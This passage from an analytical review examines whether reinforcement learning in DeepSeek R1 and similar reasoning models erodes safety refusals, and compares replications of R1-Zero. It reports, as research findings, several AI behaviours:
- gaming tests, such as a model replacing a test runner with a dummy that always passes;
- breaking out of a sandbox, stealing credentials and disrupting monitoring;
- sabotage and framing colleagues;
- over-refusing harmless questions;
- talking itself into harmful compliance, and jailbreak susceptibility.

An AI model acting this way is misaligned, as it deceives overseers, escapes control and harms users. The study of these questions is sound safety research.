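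DeepSeek applied the safety reward to R1's whole response, including the chain of thought, to catch harmful content that appeared only in the reasoning. Because the reward depended directly on the content of the reasoning, R1's safety training was not outcome reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek assigned each general question to either the safety set or the helpfulness set and used only the matching reward. R1's refusal of a safety question therefore did not reduce its helpfulness reward, and the safety reward model did not check its answers to helpfulness questions.

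The safety set had about 12,000 questions, and R1 trained on them only in its last 400 steps. Those steps covered at most 12,800 questions of all kinds if the batch size stayed the same. DeepSeek doesn't publish how many came from each set. If it drew questions in proportion to the size of each set (about 80,000 on reasoning, 66,000 on helpfulness and 12,000 on safety), R1 would have seen fewer than 1,000 safety questions. R1 may also have learned some refusals by imitation, since part of its fine-tuning data came from DeepSeek-V3's fine-tuning data.

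### R1 compared with DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek's online service has an external filter that checks each user message against a list of keywords. If there is a match, DeepSeek-V3 reviews the exchange and the service may withdraw the response. The filter isn't part of the downloadable weights, so only the scores measured without it describe the models' own dispositions.

DeepSeek wrote an in-house test of 1,120 questions, half in Chinese and half in English, and had GPT-4o sort the responses into safe, unsafe and rejected. In a sample, GPT-4o agreed with human judges more than 95% of the time. DeepSeek then repeated the test with adversarial prompts, which are worded to get around a model's safety training. It also ran HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests, and a translated version of its own test in 50 languages.

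| Test, without the external filter | DeepSeek-V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| In-house test, unsafe responses | 17.6% | 25.2% |
| In-house test, rejections | 8.1% | 5.6% |
| Adversarial prompts, unsafe responses | 36.4% | 85.9% |
| Adversarial prompts, rejections | 8.9% | 1.9% |
| HarmBench, safety score (higher is safer) | 67.0 | 35.0 |
| 50 languages, safety score (higher is safer) | 75.3 | 74.2 |

R1 is less safe than DeepSeek-V3 on every test, though the gap on the 50-language test is very small. The 7.6-point gap on the in-house test is more than four standard errors, so the choice of questions is unlikely to explain it. The gap is almost 50 points under adversarial prompts.

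DeepSeek concludes that R1's own level of safety is moderate and comparable to GPT-4o's. That is fair for direct questions, where GPT-4o's unsafe rate was 22.0%, but not for adversarial prompts, where GPT-4o's rate was 30.4% and R1's was 85.9%. GPT-4o had an advantage, because its results include any external filter that OpenAI uses. With DeepSeek's filter on, R1's unsafe rate under adversarial prompts dropped to 4.3%, although the system then rejected 87.3% of the prompts.

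DeepSeek attributes R1's poor HarmBench score to questions about intellectual property. For example, R1 writes out the lyrics of a well-known song when asked, and the benchmark counts this as unsafe. Most people would worry much less about song lyrics than about help with violence, so the explanation matters. But it probably doesn't explain all of the 32-point gap between R1 and DeepSeek-V3. Of HarmBench's 400 text prompts, 100 concern copyright. If DeepSeek used all 400, copyright could account for at most 25 points of the gap, and for less if DeepSeek-V3 also failed some of those questions, as it may well have. DeepSeek doesn't give the number of prompts it used or a score that leaves out copyright.

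The visibility of R1's reasoning explains more of the HarmBench gap between R1 and DeepSeek-V3. When DeepSeek hid the chain of thought and scored only the final answer, R1's score rose from 35.0 to 58.0, which removed 23 of the 32 points between the two models. R1 may set out harmful or copyrighted material while thinking and then leave it out of its answer, whereas DeepSeek-V3 has no separate reasoning to expose. This exposure is a real risk, because anyone who runs the public weights can read the reasoning, but it is a different fault from being willing to answer harmful requests. DeepSeek does not report separate final-answer scores for the in-house test or the adversarial prompts, so the visible reasoning may account for some of those gaps as well.

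*The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models (2025)* also scores R1's reasoning separately from its final answers, to test whether the reasoning adds to the risk. A comparison of R1-Zero with V3-Base should do the same, since R1-Zero writes a long chain of thought and V3-Base may not.

### Why the gap is not evidence of erosion

None of these results shows that reinforcement learning eroded R1's refusals. DeepSeek trained R1 and DeepSeek-V3 separately from the same base model, V3-Base, and gave them different safety training. R1's may simply have been weaker or briefer. To show erosion, researchers need to test a model that refuses harmful requests before and after reinforcement learning.

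R1's tendency to refuse could have weakened at one point in its training. If Dev3 had learned to refuse by imitation, the next 1,300 training steps, mostly on exam-style questions, could have eroded that habit before DeepSeek added the safety reward for the last 400 steps. DeepSeek published neither a safety score for Dev3 nor a checkpoint from step 1,300, so nobody can check whether this happened.

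Outside tests disagree on whether R1 is less safe than DeepSeek-V3. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* reports that R1 responded harmfully to 30.0% of HarmBench requests, rising to 72.5% under adversarial prompts, which supports DeepSeek's finding that R1 is easily manipulated. But *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) found that R1 refused 67.6% of risky questions, about 8 points more than DeepSeek-V3, and that the rate of harmful answers was 0% for R1 and 0.43% for DeepSeek-V3. Which model appears safer evidently depends on the questions and on what counts as harmful.

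Later versions complicate the picture further. *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) tested updated releases of both models on 120 harmful prompts and 96 adversarial ones.

| Model | Harmful prompts, success rate | Adversarial prompts, success rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 30.8% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 30.0% | 39.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning off | 28.3% | 34.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning on | 26.7% | 25.0% |

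Lower rates are safer. The updated R1 was as safe as the updated V3 on direct requests and much safer under adversarial prompts, the reverse of DeepSeek's result for the original pair. The last two rows are more informative because they compare a single model, DeepSeek-V3.1, with and without reasoning. Its rates were slightly lower with reasoning on, though the differences could be due to chance. A reasoning model therefore doesn't have to be less safe than one that answers directly, and the original R1's weakness probably came more from its particular training than from reasoning itself.

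### The case that refusals survive

Cho and colleagues make the best case that rewards for correct answers leave refusals intact. Part of it is mathematical. They treat a response as following one of several possible paths *r*. On a prompt *x*, path *r* succeeds with probability *g*(*r*) and is safe with probability *s*(*r*). If training maximizes success minus a KL penalty with coefficient β, the ideal trained model gives each path the probability

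$$p^{*}(r\mid x)=\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(r\mid x)\,e^{g(r)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where *p*<sub>ref</sub> is the probability before training and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one. Training multiplies the weight of successful paths and leaves everything else in proportion. With *w* = *e*<sup>*g*/β</sup>, the change in the safety rate is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(s,w)}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[w]}$$

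If safe and unsafe paths are equally likely to succeed, the covariance between safety and success is zero, and training doesn't change how safe the model is. GRPO should give the same result, because its advantages affect a habit only to the extent that it correlates with correct answers.

The proof has a serious gap, though. The formula gives the best response to the prompts used in training, which are mathematics or code questions. It doesn't determine how the model responds to a dangerous request that never appears in training. A neural network uses the same weights for every prompt, so learning to solve equations can change how it responds to questions about weapons, and experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

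Rewarding correct answers could also discourage refusals, since a model that declines an exam question is marked wrong. About 17,000 of DeepSeek's training questions were multiple-choice chemistry and biology, where a cautious chat model might occasionally refuse. Training would make those refusals less likely, and could also make the model less likely to refuse questions it should refuse. V3-Base had few refusals to discourage, but a safety-trained model would have many.

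Cho and colleagues also prove a worst-case limit on the change in safety, but it is too loose to reassure anyone. Suppose that a model answers correctly 15.6% of the time before training, as R1-Zero did on AIME, and always afterwards. If training only reweights the paths, the limit is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{0.156}-1}\approx 2.3$$

A safety rate can't change by more than 1, so this limit doesn't rule out any possible change. It also measures distance from a fixed reference model, but DeepSeek replaced its reference model every 400 steps.

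### What the pooled average hides

The experiments are stronger evidence than the theory. Cho and colleagues report that, across six comparisons, reinforcement learning lowered the rate of harmful responses by an average of 3.2 percentage points, while fine-tuning on reasoning examples raised it by 24.75 points. They conclude that reinforcement learning with checkable answers maintains safety.

However, the average combines base models with chat models, and only the chat models had refusal training to lose. The table below separates the two groups, using the rates Cho and colleagues publish for each collection of prompts and weighting every prompt equally. REINFORCE++ is another reinforcement learning algorithm.

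| Starting model | Training | Harmful before | Harmful after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | GRPO, mathematics | 26.0% | 28.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (base) | GRPO, mathematics | 59.8% | 51.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (base) | REINFORCE++, mathematics | 59.8% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (chat) | GRPO, code | 14.5% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (chat) | GRPO, mathematics | 14.5% | 16.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (chat) | GRPO, mathematics | 9.8% | 13.8% |
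| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (chat) | Fine-tuning (OpenThinker) | 9.8% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (chat) | Fine-tuning (s1.1) | 9.8% | 44.1% |

The average improvement comes entirely from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which began with a very high rate of harmful responses. All three chat models became slightly more harmful after reinforcement learning. Two of the increases could be chance, but the 32-billion-parameter model's increase of 4.0 points is more than three standard errors. Most of that increase comes from the largest collection of prompts, on which the model's rate rose from 9.9% to 15.7%.

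Reinforcement learning seemed to erode refusals slightly in the largest chat model, but far less than fine-tuning did from the same starting model, which raised the rate by 15 points in one case and 34 in the other. Cho and colleagues also stopped training early and kept a KL penalty, so their experiment covers only mild training and can't show what 10,400 steps with a moving reference would do to a chat model.

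### The case that refusals wear away

Yong and Bach (2025) reach a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Self-Jailbreaking*. They tested nine reasoning models, and the models they were made from, on the 313 harmful prompts of StrongReject, another public benchmark. The original models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of the prompts. The reasoning models did so for 60% to 95%, although their extra training was on harmless subjects such as mathematics and code.

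GPT-5 scored each answer from 1 to 5, and any score above 1 counted as harmful, even if the answer was mostly unhelpful but contained one useful detail. This low threshold does not explain the large increase, because Yong and Bach applied it to the original models too.

They trace part of the problem to the chain of thought. A model would recognize that a request was harmful and then talk itself into helping, for instance by assuming an innocent purpose that the user hadn't mentioned. This accounted for 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model. The models could still recognize harm, and classed 95% to 99% of the prompts as unsafe when asked directly, but they had become less disposed to act on that judgement.

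Yong and Bach tested the explanation on s1.1-7B by measuring its internal activity along two directions, one associated with compliance and one with seeing a request as harmful. After a sentence that excused the request, compliance rose by 3.1 and perceived harm fell by 2.9. When they made the model rewrite the sentence without the excuse, both measures barely changed. Artificially raising perceived harm at that point brought back refusals. This is good evidence that the excuses help cause the harmful answers, at least in that model.

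Most of the nine models, including s1.1-7B, learned to reason by imitation, so they provide little evidence about reinforcement learning. Yong and Bach list two as trained by reinforcement learning alone, but neither isolates its effect. Nvidia's Nemotron model started from one of DeepSeek's distilled models, according to a footnote, so it had already been fine-tuned on the 800,000 samples. The starting model for the other, UniReason-Qwen3-14B-RL, is listed only as "Qwen3", which could mean either a base or a chat version. If its developers started from the base version, it may have had no trained refusals to lose.

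### Why the two sides disagree less than they seem to

Cho and colleagues, like Yong and Bach, found a large loss of safety after fine-tuning in models from the s1.1 family, which learned from only about 1,000 reasoning examples. The two studies differ on reinforcement learning, where Cho and colleagues found three small increases and Yong and Bach have almost no clean evidence.

Long reasoning in the training data seems to be an important cause of the damage from fine-tuning. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) compared a model fine-tuned on mathematics solutions that included long reasoning with one fine-tuned on solutions that did not. Harmful prompts succeeded 53.7% of the time against the first model and 23.3% against the second. The first model also made excuses for harmful requests in 67.3% of cases, compared with 31.0% for the second. Across the first model's checkpoints,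 the success rate of harmful prompts and the rate of excuses rose and fell together (correlation 0.98).

Thousands of steps of outcome training might still weaken refusals as fine-tuning does, only more slowly, if long reasoning can lead a model to justify complying with requests it would otherwise refuse. The chat models in Cho and colleagues' experiment may have kept most of their refusals because their training was too short to give them the habit of reasoning at great length, which R1-Zero did develop. DeepSeek-V3.1 was no less safe in its reasoning mode, which counts against any simple version of this explanation, but its developers may have trained it to be safe while reasoning.

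*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent comparison, doesn't settle the matter. It compares models made by fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and distillation with chat models on six aspects of trustworthiness. Its most striking result, a fall in the safety score from 80% to 20%, is for distilled models. For the models trained by reinforcement learning, it reports the following changes on ordinary prompts.

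| Measure | Chat models | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score | 17.7% | 31.4% |
| Responses with stereotypes | 4.9% | 14.4% |
| Refusals of harmless ethics questions | 0.5% | 15.8% |

The models in the last row refused more harmless questions than before, which goes against the idea that reasoning training simply makes models more compliant. But the comparison probably doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Kini and colleagues compare one of the models, DeepScaleR-1.5B, with the chat model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, although its developers trained it from DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. On ordinary toxicity prompts, DeepScaleR's KL divergence from the chat model was 346, close to the distilled model's 357, so most of its distance from the chat model was probably there before reinforcement learning began.

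The best evidence suggests that short runs of outcome reinforcement learning reduce refusals slightly or not at all, and that training a model to imitate long reasoning reduces them much more. A cleaner test would be to take a safety-trained chat model, reward it only for correct answers over thousands of steps, and measure its refusals along the way.

Restoring lost refusals also seems to take little data. Yong and Bach retrained s1.1-7B with 50 examples of safe reasoning added to its training data, and its rate of harmful answers on StrongReject fell from 80.2% to 4.9%, with no loss of reasoning ability. About 37% of its safe responses still contained an excuse for the request before refusing it. DeepSeek applied R1's safety reward at the very end of training, so this reward could have repaired earlier damage in the same way, and R1's final scores wouldn't show the damage.

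## Other models trained by reinforcement learning from a base model

Other groups have repeated R1-Zero's method on different base models, which helps to show which of its habits come from the method and which come from V3-Base or chance. Most of these groups used far smaller models and measured accuracy much more thoroughly than behaviour.

### Ten base models, one recipe

The widest comparison is SimpleRL-Zoo, a set of ten models that Zeng and colleagues trained with GRPO on mathematics problems. Five of the base models are general Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and a sixth is Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The others are Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-Math-7B, and two Mistral models with 7 and 24 billion parameters.

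In each iteration, a model wrote 8 responses to each of 1,024 questions. Over about 100 iterations, it wrote roughly 820,000 responses, or 15% of the 5.3 million in R1-Zero's run. But each model trained on only about 8,000 questions, so it went through them about 13 times, compared with 1.6 times for R1-Zero.

Responses grew longer in nine of the ten models. The exception was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which can handle only about 4,000 tokens at a time and already did well on the training problems. DeepSeek-Math-7B's responses grew from about 300 tokens to more than 1,200 within 80 iterations. Zeng and colleagues had removed GRPO's division by response length, so the length bias that Liu and colleagues describe can't have caused this growth. R1-Zero's responses would therefore probably have grown even without that bias.

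The extra length wasn't always useful. Mistral-7B often kept writing until it reached the limit, and its responses consisted of "incoherent, mixed-language gibberish". This looks like a failed run, quite different from R1-Zero's habit of switching languages within a workable solution. Zeng and colleagues didn't count language switches in the other nine models.

Problem difficulty also mattered. On the easiest problems, Qwen2.5-7B's responses became shorter during training, while on the hardest, Mistral-7B's became longer without becoming more accurate.

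In a separate experiment, Zeng and colleagues gave a reward of −1 to any response that didn't put its answer in a box, so a correct answer without a box scored lower than a wrong answer in one. Llama-3.1-8B's responses quickly grew longer without becoming more accurate, and training eventually collapsed. Qwen2.5-7B didn't have these problems at first, but later its accuracy fell and its reasoning became shorter. DeepSeek's format reward was milder, but the experiment shows that a small formatting rule can change how a model reasons.

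### Checking and backtracking

To track reasoning habits, Zeng and colleagues had GPT-4o look for four behaviours in the models' solutions to olympiad problems. These were checking a result (verification), abandoning a failed approach (backtracking), dividing a problem into smaller steps, and working through several cases. They describe these changes:

| Base model | Change during reinforcement learning |
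|---|---|
| Mistral-24B | Verification and backtracking rose from nearly 0% of responses to about 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Math-7B | Verification and working through cases rose about three- to fourfold from a low level |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B and 1.5B | Dividing problems into steps rose four- to fivefold, with smaller rises in verification and working through cases |
| Qwen2.5-7B and 32B | Little change, because the behaviours were already common |
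| Mistral-7B | No noticeable growth from a low level |

Mistral-24B gives the clearest evidence that outcome rewards can make self-correction much more common, because the base model almost never corrected itself. In one example, the trained model substitutes its first solution back into the original expression, finds that it fails, writes "let's try another possibility" and reaches the right answer.

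The increases in the smaller models are harder to interpret because, for example, DeepSeek-Math-7B's responses also became about four times as long. GPT-4o was instructed to "actively identify and emphasize" helpful behaviours, which may have inflated all the rates, though its instructions were the same before and after the models were trained.

The base Qwen2.5-32B already checked its work, so the same behavior in the trained model doesn't show that reinforcement learning produced it. The two larger Qwen models wrote longer responses after training without reflecting noticeably more often, so length and self-correction don't always increase together.

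Zeng and colleagues also compared GPT-4o's judgements with a search for words such as "recheck", "wait" and "however". In DeepSeek-Math-7B, these words remained rare throughout training, while GPT-4o found more and more checking and backtracking. Because a model can recalculate a result without using such words, DeepSeek's count of ten reflective words in R1-Zero may have missed some self-correction.

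The results also bear on Kambhampati's argument that training makes an already likely correct answer the most likely one. If that were all it did, the base model should catch up when given enough attempts. Zeng and colleagues measured how often Mistral-24B, before and after training, solved a problem at least once in a given number of attempts. On two sets of contest problems, the trained model led by 13 to 30 percentage points at every number of attempts up to 128. Training evidently does more than favor one of a handful of likely answers. But 128 attempts would usually miss a method that the base model uses once in 10,000 responses, so the result doesn't show that training created methods the base model lacked.

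### Instruction following rose in all ten

All ten models in SimpleRL-Zoo improved on IF-Eval, whereas R1-Zero's score fell. The gains ranged from 2.9 points (Qwen2.5-Math-7B) to 9.0 points (Llama-3.1-8B). Any one of the smallest gains could be due to chance, but if each score were equally likely to rise or fall, the probability of all ten rising would be 1 in 1,024.

The models had plenty of room to improve. The best base model, Qwen2.5-32B, rose from 24.6% to 31.2%, still well below R1-Zero's 46.6%. V3-Base's reported score of 58.6% is more than twice that of any of these base models. The scores aren't directly comparable, because V3-Base is much larger and the two groups may have used different prompts. But such a large gap adds to the suspicion that DeepSeek tested V3-Base with an unusually favourable prompt.

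### What fine-tuning did first

Zeng and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning before reinforcement learning changes which habits develop. They fine-tuned Mistral-24B on about 15,000 short solutions to mathematics problems and then ran the same reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned versions started with higher scores but ended with lower accuracy and shorter responses than the version trained directly from the base model. They also did less checking, backtracking and working through cases.

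General chat data had a similar effect on accuracy. Without fine-tuning, Mistral-24B averaged 49.6% on six mathematics tests after reinforcement learning. With 20 steps of fine-tuning first (about 10,000 examples), it reached 44.6%, and with 1,000 steps it reached 34.4%. These are the best results within 100 iterations, so the fine-tuned models might have caught up in a longer run.

A likely explanation is that the model learned from short, direct solutions to answer without checking, so GRPO had fewer examples of checking to reward.

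R1's cold-start data consisted instead of long chains of thought that included reflection. Zeng and colleagues suggest that such data may avoid the problem, so their result doesn't imply that R1's cold start suppressed self-correction. It does suggest that the content of the cold-start examples influenced what the next stage could reinforce.

### Two runs from the same Qwen model

DeepSeek repeated the method on a smaller model, training Qwen2.5-32B-Zero for more than 10,000 steps, and compared the result with imitation. It reported the model's benchmark scores but not its habits. Outsiders can't measure those habits because DeepSeek didn't release the model's weights.

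*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) started from the same base model and released its weights, code and data. It used PPO instead of GRPO, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and no format reward or KL penalty. The 32-billion-parameter model trained for 1,100 steps on about 129,000 mathematics and reasoning problems, then for another 100 steps on about 13,000 that it rarely solved.

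| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-32B-Zero | Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0 | 48.1 |
| MATH-500 | 91.6 | 92.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0 | 55.5 |

Hu and colleagues may have trained their model more than DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5-32B-Zero, although they emphasize that they needed only a tenth as many steps. Each of their steps used 8,192 responses, for a total of about 9.8 million. If DeepSeek used the same batch size as for R1-Zero, 512, Qwen2.5-32B-Zero would have sampled a little over 5 million responses in 10,000 steps.

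The nearly identical scores suggest that GRPO, the KL penalty and the format reward weren't essential to R1-Zero's gains in ability. The format reward may not have been needed for R1-Zero's tagged layout either. Hu and colleagues found that the base model often used the right tags when prompted to, and soon almost always did. Their reward still encouraged the tags indirectly, because the program looked for the answer between them and gave 0 if it found none.

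Hu and colleagues trained models of four sizes, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and responses grew longer in all of them, as they had in R1-Zero. In a test on the 7-billion-parameter model, length grew most without a KL constraint. This partly supports DeepSeek's suggestion that PPO's usual KL penalty restrains length, though adding the KL term to the training objective, as GRPO does, also slowed growth.

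The evidence for more self-correction is weaker. Hu and colleagues searched for five expressions, including "wait," and "recheck", and found that correct responses containing any of them were longer than the average response throughout training. That would happen even if the expressions appeared at random. At a rate of one per 2,000 tokens, about 22% of 500-token responses would contain one, compared with 86% of 4,000-token responses. Accuracy and response length also jumped around step 680, and when Hu and colleagues read responses from before and after the jump, they noticed more pronounced reflection in the later ones. But they don't report whether the share of responses with reflection rose.

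Most of these experiments used both Chinese and English questions, as R1-Zero's training did. Hu and colleagues found that training on English questions alone was more stable and gave better results, but they didn't measure how often the model mixed languages. The weights are public, so anyone could now measure this.

### Why the base model matters

Many such experiments start from Qwen2.5 models, which makes it hard to tell where a habit came from. According to Zeng and colleagues, Alibaba pretrained these models on a great deal of synthetic data, and they could already follow instructions and reflect on their work before reinforcement learning. A Qwen model that sounds like a chat assistant after reinforcement learning may therefore have started out that way.

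If the pretraining data isn't public, even a careful comparison before and after reinforcement learning leaves some doubt about whether the training created a habit. The base model may have seen thousands of examples of the habit, or even the test questions, and reinforcement learning may only have elicited what it had already learned. DeepSeek's control with Qwen2-Math-7B doesn't remove this doubt, because that model's training text isn't public either.

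The Allen Institute for AI publishes the text that its Olmo models learn from. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes RL-Zero, a family of models trained by reinforcement learning from a 7-billion-parameter base model. Separate runs rewarded mathematics, code, precise instruction following and general chat, and another combined all four. The mathematics run used about 13,300 problems, with responses of up to 16,000 tokens, and made most of its gains in the first couple hundred steps. Its AIME scores were close to those of DAPO, an earlier run from Qwen2.5-32B with about ten times as many steps.

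The researchers controlled the training data, so they could test how it affected response length. They applied the same kind of reinforcement learning to two early versions of the base model that differed in their midtraining, a late phase of pretraining on selected text. Responses grew longer in one version but stayed about the same length in the other, which had seen too little reasoning text. The reward alone was therefore not enough to produce R1-Zero's long reasoning. *Olmo 3* adds that the second model didn't learn to backtrack or check its answers, but it infers this from the flat response length instead of counting those behaviours.

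Open data also let the researchers check for memorized test answers. They removed overlaps between the training questions and the pretraining text, then trained a copy of the model with random rewards. In some earlier experiments on other models, random rewards had raised scores about as much as real ones, possibly by bringing out memorized solutions. Here, scores stayed flat or fell, so the improvement in the real runs came from rewarding correct answers.

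The run with random rewards could also have served as a control for studying dispositions, but *Olmo 3* gives only benchmark scores for it. The paper reports no measurements of language mixing, readability or safety for the RL-Zero models. Researchers have used open data to study length and memorization, but not to trace a habit such as writing "wait" back to particular documents.

### Other rewards

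R1-Zero's results carry over to another outcome reward only if the same habits help a model earn it. *Olmo 3* reports that its 7-billion-parameter Think model's IF-Eval score rose from 75.9% to 88.2% when instruction following was included among the rewards. That model had already been fine-tuned, so it isn't directly comparable to R1-Zero. In the RL-Zero run that combined all four rewards, the model improved in every area, but less than in the runs with a single reward.

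R1-Zero's rewards were also unusually hard to cheat, because the model couldn't edit the reference answers or the hidden tests. Multiple-choice questions were a partial exception. A guess among four to eight options is right 12.5% to 25% of the time, so guessing is always better than admitting ignorance. Hu and colleagues left out multiple-choice questions because their reward program couldn't judge them reliably.

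### When models learn to exploit the reward

Many newer models train as agents that can run commands and edit files, which gives them more ways to cheat. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They trained models on coding tasks whose tests had known flaws, and the models learned to exploit those flaws. The models then behaved badly in unrelated evaluations, for example by sabotaging work and cooperating with malicious users.

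The starting models differed from V3-Base because Anthropic had given them information about the flaws, either in the prompt or through synthetic documents added to their pretraining. The models trained on the documents were also briefly fine-tuned on coding transcripts before reinforcement learning.

Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with open models. They trained Olmo models on about 70,000 synthetic documents describing three exploits, then instruction-tuned them, and then trained them on programming problems. Both sizes of Olmo learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. On a test of whether a model would frame a colleague, one 7-billion-parameter Olmo did so 65% of the time, while a second run that differed only in its random seed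 did so 39% of the time. A gap that large is a reason not to draw conclusions about any disposition from a single run, including R1-Zero's.

Golechha and colleagues also ran the same reinforcement learning with the exploits disabled, which is closer to R1-Zero's training. The 7-billion-parameter model still drifted slightly towards misaligned behaviour, so the exploits may not explain all of the change. The synthetic documents may also have contributed, since they made the 32-billion-parameter Olmo more misaligned even before reinforcement learning.

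In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B on a varied set of flawed coding tasks without telling them about the flaws. Both models found exploits on their own. GPT-OSS-120B even replaced the test runner with a dummy that always reported success, often writing "let's cheat" first. Yet misbehaviour stayed near zero on the six evaluations from Anthropic's study, except that Kimi sometimes disrupted monitoring, as it had before training.

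Yudelson and Ivanov think the models learned a set of tricks rather than a general drive to maximize reward. Their result may differ from Anthropic's because the synthetic documents had taught Anthropic's models to see reward hacking as a single trait, perhaps a malicious one. Yudelson and Ivanov's training may also have been too short or too narrow to produce wider effects.

Anthropic's later experiment suggests that more extensive training can produce severe misbehaviour. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 of Anthropic's real training environments that they knew to be exploitable. In simulations, the model broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to obtain an answer key. Before this training, it never made such attacks. After training, it still appeared aligned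 in tests with no visible grader and no way to gain reward by misbehaving, so an ordinary safety evaluation could easily have missed the problem.

The models in these experiments could already act as assistants or agents, and their training rewarded actions that the developers didn't want. R1-Zero started from a model that barely answered questions, and its reward was mostly sound. Its mild faults, language mixing and bare answers, weren't ways of cheating, so they aren't evidence for or against the finding that cheating can spread to other behaviour.

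### Which traits recur

The table compares R1-Zero's reported traits with the results of the other runs. The SimpleRL-Zoo entry on harmful answers comes from Cho and colleagues, who tested two of its models. R1-Zero's rate of harmful answers is unknown.

| Trait | SimpleRL-Zoo | Qwen2.5-32B-Zero | Open-Reasoner-Zero | Olmo 3 RL-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer responses | Recurs in 9 of 10 | Not measured | Recurs | Recurs if the base saw enough reasoning text |
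| More self-correction | Recurs in several, but not in Qwen2.5-7B or 32B | Not measured | Suggested, but no rate reported | Not measured directly |
| Lower IF-Eval score | Does not recur | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| Language mixing | Not measured, apart from one failed run | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| Poor readability | Not measured, apart from one failed run | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
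| Bare final answers | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| More harmful answers than the base | No clear rise in two models | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
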